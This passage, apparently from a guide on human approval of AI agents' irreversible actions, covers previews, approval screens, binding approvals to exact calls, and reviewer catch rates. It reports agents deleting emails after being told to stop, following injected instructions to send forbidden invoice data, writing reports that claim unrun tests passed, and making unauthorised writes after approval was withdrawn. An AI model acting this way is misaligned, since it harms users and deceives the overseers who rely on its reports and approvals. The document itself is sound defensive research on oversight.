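The copy also has to resemble the original. TechRadar reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked as intended. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and did not stop when she told it to. The manager's test database could mislead her similarly if it held 50 invented customers, none of whom used the API.

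Another substitute is to apply the write to a small first batch and check the result before continuing. This shows the actual effects, including those in outside systems, but it can harm the records in the batch. The batch should include records from every group. A batch of the 20 oldest accounts, for example, might miss all the API customers if the company introduced the API later. The harness also has to wait long enough for problems to appear, which could be days if the affected customers notice only when a nightly report fails.

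If none of these is practical, the preview should show what is unknown, as Terraform does with "known after apply". The manager's preview could read: "Invoices: 14,994 will be deleted. Farewell messages: unknown, because the mail service has no preview." She can then ask a colleague to check the mail service before she approves. Without the second sentence, she would probably assume that nobody would receive a message.

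### Changes too large to read

Reviewers are unlikely to read a list of 1,312 accounts or a 400-file diff carefully. Grouping similar changes helps when there are many of them. If an agent has renamed a function throughout a project, the harness can use an ordinary renaming tool to make the same change on a separate copy of the original code, then compare the two results. The reviewer then reads only the places where they differ.

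A random sample is good at revealing common errors but much worse at finding a rare harmful row. In the September case, about 87% of the files came from the live project, so a few random files shown with their real locations would almost certainly have included a live one.

Suppose a change affects *N* rows, *h* of them harmful, and the reviewer sees a random sample of *n*. The chance that the first row in the sample is harmless is (*N* − *h*)/*N*. If it is, the chance for the second is (*N* − *h* − 1)/(*N* − 1), because one harmless row has gone. The chance that the sample contains no harmful row is the product of *n* such fractions:

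(*N* − *h*)/*N* × (*N* − *h* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *h* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

When the sample is a small part of the whole, this is close to (1 − *h*/*N*)^*n*. For a change to 1,312 rows, the exact product gives:

| Harmful rows | Chance that a sample of 20 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 1,247 |
| 10 | 86% | 339 |
| 100 | 20% | 38 |

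If only one row is harmful, a reviewer who relies on a sample of 20 rows has at most a 1.5% chance of catching it, however carefully she reads. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, she would have to read nearly the whole list.

Searching every row works better than random sampling when the developer can describe the harm in advance. The harness can check all 1,312 accounts for active subscriptions, unpaid balances or recent use much faster than a person can read 20 of them. It can also show small groups in full and list the most extreme rows, such as the customer with the highest annual spending. Reviewers can then use the random sample to find harms that nobody thought to search for.

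The reviewer can also approve part of a change. If the manager recognises all 42 customers in the first group, she can have the harness prepare a deletion of just those accounts and leave the other 1,270 alone until she knows why they matched.

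## What the approval screen should show

A reviewer has to decide whether a write would do something the user did not want, given what has already happened. A good preview shows the write's effect, but the reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for and which of the agent's earlier steps matter. The content of approval prompts is important because many systems use them. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found some form of approval prompt in 15 of 21 production agent systems.

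### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor.

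A prompt that shows only the step where the agent sends the file to the auditor gives the reviewer no reason to refuse. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But the file contains rows the user said not to send, which the agent added several steps earlier.

A careful reviewer might open the attachment and see the rows, but that doesn't always work. Suppose an agent shares a folder with a supplier and later saves a confidential price list in it. The price list is correct and the folder is a sensible place for it, but saving it there leaks it because the supplier already has access.

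Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the agent's call to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself.

### A test of four approval screens

To find out what reviewers need to see, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens:

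- The short prompt had a brief description of the action.
- The exact call added the call's arguments.
- The full log added the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order.
- The ledger had the same facts as the full log but arranged them around the combined effect of the proposed action and the steps that led to it.

Twenty people used each screen. Each person judged 12 proposals, six that followed the user's restrictions and six that broke them, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

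| | Short prompt | Exact call | Full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Proper proposals approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is more demanding) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

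Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 of 120 with the short prompt to 39 of 120 with the full log, but decisions took more than twice as long and people found them considerably harder.

The evidence that organising the information helps is weaker. The full log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference in results should come from the arrangement. After adjustment for the task and other factors, people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe proposals, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger may therefore have made no difference to safety. It seemed to save about five seconds per decision, although the interval for that estimate nearly reaches zero.

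People approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases, and that a small diagram of where the data came from might work better.

The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a workplace. Half of the proposals were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay suspicious, but a reviewer at a company might see hundreds of safe requests before a bad one. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis or say how they assigned people to the screens. With only 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful volunteers could shift the results.

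Even so, the figures give a rough idea of when a fuller screen is worth the extra time. Compared with the short prompt, the ledger raised the catch rate by 30.8 percentage points, took 16.9 seconds longer and increased the share of proper proposals that people refused by 5.8 points. If 0.5% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour and each wrongly refused proposal costs $5, the ledger adds about $0.57 to the cost of each decision. It then pays for itself when a wrong action would cost more than about $370.

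### Finding the combined effect

The user study assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a real product, software has to work them out, and any violation it misses won't appear on the screen. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor and tested it separately, without human reviewers.

The monitor records the calls the agent makes and their effects, and never reads the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor gives it the origins of everything that went into it. If *L*(*z*) is the set of origins of a file *z*, a new file *z*′ made from inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ gets at least

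*L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

This rule is deliberately cautious because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. In the invoice case, the monitor can't decide from the file's origins alone, because an acceptable file of totals also comes from the raw rows. It has to check how the agent made the file and compare that with the user's restriction. It then labels the proposed action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its records are incomplete.

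The monitor flagged 107 of 120 unsafe proposals, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It wrongly flagged 5 of 120 proper proposals and returned "unknown" for 2. The 107 unsafe proposals it caught included 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones.

Hossain and colleagues then tested the monitor with different parts removed. It caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations without the links between files and their origins, 30 without the user's restriction, and 16 without any memory of earlier events. Removing the user's restriction also raised the number of false alarms from 5 to 15. A general warning that an action involves sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own instructions.

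The monitor can also block actions by itself. In 240 attack runs with two agents, 110 ended in an unauthorised effect when the harness approved everything, and 13 did when it blocked every violation and every unknown. With blocking, the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240.

These results come from only 24 held-out attack scenarios, repeated with variations, and from agents running on small models far behind current ones. The monitor also needs a complete record of what the agent does. With part of the record missing, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown case cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to the reviewer with a note of what is missing. They did not test how reviewers respond when the monitor reports a wrong effect as certain, which would be important to know before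 relying on it.

### A sample screen

Hossain and colleagues based the ledger on four design principles: repeat the user's restriction word for word, show the exact action that will run, state its combined effect, and let the reviewer check every claim. The invented screen below applies them to the manager's database. Suppose she had written "Delete the inactive customer accounts. Keep anyone who still pays." The agent has saved the accounts it considers inactive in a list called stale_accounts and proposes to delete them all.

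| Part of the screen | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Your request | "Delete the inactive customer accounts. Keep anyone who still pays." |
| Exact call | delete_accounts(database = "production", list = "stale_accounts") |
| Combined effect | In step 3, the agent filled this list with every account that has no login since 1 October 2025. The call would delete 1,312 accounts, including 1,198 with active subscriptions, and 14,994 invoices. |
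| Evidence | Links to the query in step 3, the full list of accounts and the subscription records |
| Not known | Whether the mail service will send farewell messages |
| Undo | You can restore the accounts and invoices for 60 days. You cannot recall any messages. |
| Choices | Delete 1,312 accounts / Edit / Refuse / Refuse and explain |

The call includes only the list's name, so without the third row the manager would have to remember how the agent made the list. With the request and the effect on the same screen, she can see that 1,198 paying customers are on a list that should contain none. The request should also include any later corrections, such as her answer to a question the agent asked partway through the task.

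The screen shows the combined effect without a label such as "violation". Hossain and colleagues also left the label out, so that the reviewer makes the judgement. A developer might want to add a warning when the monitor finds a clear conflict, but the monitor missed some violations, and people may then assume that a screen without a warning is safe.

Cloudscape Design System advises that a button's label match its action, so the manager's button reads "Delete 1,312 accounts" rather than "OK". It also recommends telling users whether the change is permanent before they decide.

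### Why the agent's summary is not enough

An agent's summary can explain why the agent proposes an action, but it is weak evidence of what the action will do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

Reports have to omit some actions, since the typical session had 59 and few users want to read about every file the agent opened. Claims that the log does not support are a more serious problem. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had searched the test files but never run them. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to a remote copy, but the log contained no push. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. The 99 came from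 claims that a simple matching program could not settle, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher.

The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. So a user who compares the two may find that they match and wrongly conclude that the agent followed its plan. The finding is based on only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show how often a report would mislead a reader about a particular change.

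These reports came after the work and an approval screen's summary comes before it, but the same model writes both. If a malicious web page has steered the agent, the page may have influenced the summary too. The screen should get the tool call from the harness and the call's effects from the affected systems. The agent's explanation can go underneath, labeled as the agent's.

Longer explanations don't solve this problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners told interviewers that they skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because it took too much time or contained too much information. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that a common layout forced people to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and a live view of its actions beside it.

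### When a clearer screen makes people too confident

A better layout can help people find errors faster without helping them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants reviewed the agent's trace (its record of steps, explanations and screenshots).

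In the first study, one task people did with the agent was to compare annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared ways to summarise the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The designs were tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows that process while hiding mistakes within each step.

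For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the ordinary trace and linked each one to its evidence. When people correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new screen, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

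The green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. To imitate an automated version, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it, even if the claim was false. An approval screen should therefore reserve check marks for facts the harness has verified. If the agent merely claims that an account is inactive, the screen should attribute the claim to the agent.

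The participants judged finished answers to questions rather than deciding whether to allow an irreversible write, so the effect on approvals could be larger or smaller. Still, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people supervising agents that wrote code. Their success at finding defects varied between tasks, but their confidence hardly changed. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A link to evidence is most useful when it leads to the fact that could change the decision, which for the manager is the list of paying customers rather than a page showing that the query ran successfully.

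### Approving a plan, a batch or a single step

Plan approval works best for correcting the agent's overall approach, such as how it decides what counts as inactive. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers drafting plans with their agents to reach a shared understanding before the work begins.

But a plan usually lacks the exact arguments, and the agent may not follow it. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. An agent may have good reason to depart from its plan, since it learns more as it works, and how far an agent departed did not predict whether the developer later corrected its code. But these departures make approval of a plan an unsound basis for running an irreversible write that the plan mentions.

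A batch is a set of exact calls, such as 20 payments, that the reviewer approves together. It can reveal an effect that no single prompt would show. Each $900 payment may look normal, but the batch shows that $18,000 will go to one vendor. The reviewer should be able to remove one payment without refusing the other 19. The calls must be final before the first one runs, so a batch doesn't suit work in which each call depends on the result of the one before it.

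Single-step approval lets the reviewer judge one exact call with the latest information. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends it when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of respondents reviewed changes step by step.

People may approve actions beyond the agent's task even when they are asked about each one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. People who received a plain-language prompt for every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

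Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan measured whether an action was part of the assigned task, but a participant might welcome an action outside it, such as a phone call that nobody requested.

Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the task, and they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, but it suggests that users who set standing rules still need a good approval screen when most of those rules tell the agent to ask.

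A developer can combine these methods. The manager might approve the plan for the whole cleanup, review the reversible deletions as one batch, and decide separately on any message to customers.

### Allow, edit, refuse, or refuse with a reason

If the approval screen offers only "allow" and "refuse", a reviewer who finds a small mistake has to reject the whole action. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when Magentic-UI asked them to approve an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two options in AWS's Bedrock Agents, a simple confirmation and "return of control", which lets a person change the action's parameters or add context before it runs.

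Editing works well when the reviewer knows the right value, such as the correct address for an email. It is less useful in the invoice case because every argument is correct and the fault is inside the file. As with the manager's revised query, the harness has to preview the edited call before requesting approval again. It must also send the person's changes to the model, or the agent will continue as if its original call had run.

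If the user refuses a call without giving a reason, the agent may look for another way to reach the same result, such as sending report.csv through a file-sharing link instead of by email. If the user writes "This file contains raw invoice rows. Send only the totals", the agent can correct the file. The harness should also add that sentence to the user's words on later approval screens, so that whoever reviews the next attempt can check whether the agent followed it.

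Cloudscape Design System recommends giving instructions for making the change by hand when the user wants it but doesn't want the agent to make it. The harness also needs a rule for when nobody answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that the agent pause and that the screen make this clear, so that a manager away from her desk doesn't approve anything by default.

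## Ensuring that the approved write is the one that runs

Suppose the manager clicks a button labelled "Delete 42 accounts". If the harness records only that she clicked it, a call that deletes 42 other accounts would also look approved. The harness therefore has to tie her approval to one exact operation, including the accounts it affects, and refuse anything else.

Real products have failed to ensure that the approved write is the one that runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the person gave it. In the other five, the product still accepted the approval after a change that should have invalidated it. An attacker or an ordinary bug can therefore make the executed operation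 differ from the displayed one.

Agent frameworks vary in what they attach an approval to. Symfony's guide *Human in the Loop* first shows a prompt with each call's name and arguments. But its later code for remembering decisions stores only the tool's name, so if a manager chose "always" to approve deleting one test account, the agent could then delete every customer without asking again. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* ties an ordinary approval to a single call's ID, and Santos-Grueiro found that OpenAI's software also compares the arguments when the tool runs.

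### From the proposed call to the result

A harness can bind an approval to a write in these steps:

1. Freeze the call. The harness saves the function, its arguments, the target system and the account it will use. It replaces anything whose meaning could change, such as "yesterday" or the name of a list, with the actual values.
2. Compute a fingerprint. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the saved call into a short string, and changing even one character of the call gives a different string. The harness first puts the arguments into a standard order, so that the same call always has the same fingerprint.
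3. Show the content. The harness builds the preview and the approval screen from the saved call.
4. Record the approval with the fingerprint, the reviewer's name, the time and an expiry time.
5. Check again. Just before execution, the harness recomputes the fingerprint, looks for an unused approval that matches it, and confirms that the relevant records haven't changed.
6. Execute the saved call and mark the approval as used.
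7. Compare the result with the preview.

The first step matters because a fingerprint can reveal changes only in the data it was computed from. The sample approval screen showed a call to delete everything in a list called stale_accounts. If the agent added accounts to the list after the approval, the call and its fingerprint would stay the same. The frozen call should therefore contain the identifiers of the 42 accounts. Scripts have the same weakness, because a script can load other files, and those files can change without changing the script's fingerprint. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) extends the approval from the named file to the files it refers to.

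A pause for approval can also undo the freezing. In LangChain's software for building agents, a step that pauses for an answer restarts from the beginning when the answer arrives. If that step also chose the accounts, it may choose different ones the second time, and if it sent an email before pausing, it will send another. The developer can avoid both problems by choosing and saving the accounts in an earlier step and putting every write after the pause.

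Marking the approval as used prevents the agent from running the same call twice. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, issues a permit for one operation with its exact arguments. It specifies that a call uses up its permit even if the tool then fails, because a failed call may still have changed something.

The last step needs some judgement because a difference between preview and result can be harmless. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes, of which Terraform made only one. Terraform reread a value during the run and found it unchanged, so the second object needed no update. If an approved change proves unnecessary, logging it is enough, but a change that nobody approved should stop the agent and alert a person.

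### A record that changes after the preview

Suppose the manager reviews the deletion of a single account, Harrow Prints, and the customer returns while she is reading:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness prepares the preview. The account is at version 7, with no login since March 2025. |
| 10:03 | Harrow Prints logs in and buys a new subscription. The database raises the account to version 8. |
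| 10:04 | The manager approves the deletion. Her screen still shows the 10:00 preview. |
| 10:05 | The harness asks the database to delete the account only if it is still at version 7. The database deletes nothing. |
| 10:06 | The harness shows her a new preview, which includes the subscription. |

The request at 10:05 could be:

```
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id = 2041 AND version = 7;
```

The database reports that it deleted 0 rows, which the harness must treat as a refusal even though the command succeeded. The condition has to be part of the deletion itself, because if the harness read the version first and then sent the deletion, the customer could log in between the two.

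The version number must also change whenever something relevant does. A login or a subscription is probably recorded in a separate table, which leaves the account's own row unchanged, so the developer has to make those events raise the account's version too.

If one of 42 accounts has changed since the approval, the harness can delete the other 41 and send that one back to the manager for review, provided the approval screen showed that this could happen. It should reject the whole batch if the changes depend on each other, such as the two halves of a transfer between accounts.

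### Approvals that end before the write

A version check doesn't detect a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing it doesn't change the record. The harness therefore has to check the approval as well, and Santos-Grueiro shows why it must check both together. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second person approves the change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. If the harness checks separately for an approval still in force and an approval for the current version, the first approval satisfies one check and the second satisfies the other, even though no approval in force covers version 8. The harness has to find a single approval that meets every condition.

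This is harder when one service stores the approvals and another stores the data, since an approval can end while the write is on its way. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a permit for one exact write that the approval service issues shortly before execution. The data service uses it up in the same operation as the write. If the reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the write can happen at most

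*τ* + 2*ε*

after the approval service issues the reservation. With a 60-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, that is 62 seconds. Withdrawing the approval during this time doesn't stop the write. A shorter reservation narrows the gap, but more reservations will expire before anyone can use them.

Ordinary approvals should expire too, because a version number doesn't show whether the manager who approved the write has changed her mind or the company has a new policy. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes one kind of approval request that can wait for months and another that ends at a time the developer sets. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies before the write if the wait has been long. OpenAI recommends saving a version marker with the paused task, since the developer may change the tools or the model before it resumes. AWS suggests passing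 the request to another reviewer or blocking the operation if nobody answers in time.

### Saved plans that go stale

Terraform uses a version check of this kind to catch outdated saved plans. Replying to kansberry's HashiCorp forum post, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, forum member apparentlymart explained that each saved version of Terraform's record has a serial number, which rises with every new version, and a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to. Terraform stores both in the plan and refuses to apply it unless both still match the latest record.

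This check compares the plan with Terraform's record, not with the servers and databases themselves. If an engineer resizes a server by hand, the serial number stays the same and the plan still passes. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* recommends preventing such outside changes when Terraform applies plans without asking for confirmation. The check can also refuse a plan because of an unrelated change, since one serial number covers every object in the record.

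After a refusal, the reviewer needs to know what changed. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests saving the old and new plans as text and running a diff on them. A harness could show this diff above the new plan, which still needs its own approval.

### Repeating a request without repeating its effect

If the connection drops after the harness sends an approved $900 payment, retrying could pay the vendor twice. As Stripe explains in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, the sender cannot determine whether the first request succeeded.

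An idempotency key solves this problem. The sender attaches this label to a request so that repeating the request takes effect only once. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its interface saves the response to the first request with a given key and returns that response whenever the same request is repeated with the key. If a later request uses the key with different parameters, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error.

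The harness should create a separate key for each approved payment and save it with the approval before sending the first request. If the model supplied the key, it might generate a new one for each attempt, and Stripe would treat each attempt as a new payment. The call's fingerprint is also a poor key, because the manager may want to pay the same vendor $900 twice, and both calls would have the same fingerprint.

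Keys have limits that the developer has to look up for each service. Stripe may remove a version 1 key once it is 24 hours old, and it then treats a request with that key as new. A harness that resumes after more than a day should therefore search for the payment before sending it again. Services also respond to repeated requests differently. According to Primer's *Idempotency Key*, if a payment has already gone through, Primer ignores the second request and returns a 409 error. An agent that read this error as a failed payment might try to pay another way.

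Resending the same request with the same key doesn't need another approval, because it can't do more than the person already approved. If the service doesn't support keys, the stricter rule in *Agenra* is safer, and someone should find out what happened before approving another attempt.

Some requests are safe to repeat without an idempotency key. Deleting account 2041 twice has the same result as deleting it once, but deleting "the oldest account" twice removes two accounts. Freezing the call prevents this because it replaces the description with an account number.

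### When 300 of 500 changes succeed

A database transaction can prevent a half-finished batch, but outside services may accept only one change at a time. Suppose the manager approves a 5% price increase for 500 customers, and the billing service needs a separate request for each. The service starts to fail partway through, and the harness stops. The screen should account for all 500 customers:

| Result | Customers | Next step |
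|---|---|---|
| Price changed | 300 | Keep the new price or restore the old one |
| Refused because the record had changed | 12 | Review a new preview |
| Unknown because no response arrived | 3 | Wait while the harness looks up the price |
| Not attempted | 185 | Continue or stop |

If the agent received only a single message such as "Price update failed" and started again from the beginning, the 300 customers who already had the new price would pay 10.25% more instead of 5%. The harness can prevent this by freezing each customer's new price in dollars and giving each request its own key.

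The manager also needs to know what happens if she does nothing. Leaving some customers on the old price for another day may be acceptable, but not if invoices go out tonight. The screen should show that deadline and offer to restore the old prices while this is still possible. If she continues, her original approval can cover the 185 remaining customers, as long as it hasn't expired and their records haven't changed.

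These counts should come from the billing service, since the harness's record may be incomplete after a failure. HashiCorp describes a support case in which Terraform's record no longer listed an object that still existed, likely because a failed run had deleted and recreated the object but never saved the final record. Version 2 of Stripe's API does some of the recovery itself. On a retry, it skips the operations that succeeded and tries to complete the rest.

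### Where to enforce the check

Adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, such as "Never change a record unless the approval is still valid", doesn't replace this work. The model may follow the instruction, but nothing stops a call that violates it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the Claude Code program enforces the permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt or project file influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

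Santos-Grueiro tested such a prompt with five models on 18 tasks involving local services. The prompt permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In each run below, somebody withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised write.

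| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of the requests. The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could reveal the change. GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorised write in 8 of the other 14 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The strongest models nearly always obeyed the rule when they received a notice of the change, but most models seldom checked for changes themselves.

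When the service repeated the check as part of the write, no unauthorised write went through. The design guarantees this, so it is more informative that the service refused none of the legitimate writes in the runs where nothing changed. In Santos-Grueiro's timing tests, the check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

The harness must run its check before every call that writes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that some of its automatic checks run only on the first agent in a chain, and others only on the agent that gives the final answer. A helper agent between them could make a write that neither check covers. OpenAI therefore recommends putting the check next to the tool that makes the change.

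Even then, an agent that can run shell commands may reach the same data another way. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's rules against reading or editing a file don't apply to a script that opens the file itself, and recommends a sandbox that restricts every process. For a database, the equivalent is to give the agent a read-only login. A separate program holds the login that can delete, and uses it only for a call with a matching approval. PocketOS had no such barrier between its agent and Railway's API.

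The agent must not be able to create approvals either. In one AWS design, the workflow pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application, which has the credentials to return the token with the reviewer's answer. If approvals were stored in a file the agent could edit, the agent could approve its own calls.

When the check blocks a write, the harness should tell the agent why and what it may do instead. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the result to production after somebody had silently withdrawn the approval. The release service blocked the release, and in 11 of 12 runs GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 published to a staging site instead. They had separate permission to do this, and their instructions named it as the fallback.

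## Measuring whether reviewers catch wrong actions

A harness that runs exactly what a reviewer approves will also run any wrong action the reviewer misses. The protection an approval step gives therefore depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. A tester can measure this only with proposals already known to be wrong.

### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

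In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

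The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that allows or blocks tool calls, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and the drop could reflect differences between them as well as fatigue. For example, testers who clicked quickly from the start may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the dangerous command.

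### What the testers added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in total, so the classifier also blocked the other 137. Together, the testers and the classifier therefore caught 943 of the 1,053 commands and missed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
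|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring permission from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers were also least useful where the classifier failed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 5.2% of the 116 it missed. If the two kinds of miss had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 rather than 6. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too, which is a problem for a developer who wants a person to catch what the software misses.

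A person who knows something the software doesn't can add more, but the testers had little such knowledge because the project wasn't theirs.

The study also reports decisions on dangerous commands but not how many harmless commands either reviewer refused. Both numbers are needed to judge a reviewer, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones.

### How far the result applies to other reviewers

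The testers did not own the code and would have lost nothing if the command had run. People protecting their own work have more reason to read each prompt, so their catch rate could be higher.

Anthropic has some evidence from real users, who had something to lose. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. The results suggest that harmful actions get past real users too, but they don't show what share of harmful actions do.

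Developers also admit to approving actions without much attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Sixty-five respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types, they reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did.

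Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents didn't review actions more carefully either. Of this group, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' own accounts, and skipping a close review can be sensible when an action is harmless.

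The test also used commands rather than diffs or previews. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with fuller approval screens caught more unsafe proposals than people with a short prompt. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a reviewer who sees a good preview of a rare, important change.

People who read code carefully don't necessarily read commands carefully. Of the 105 developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may be more likely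 both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

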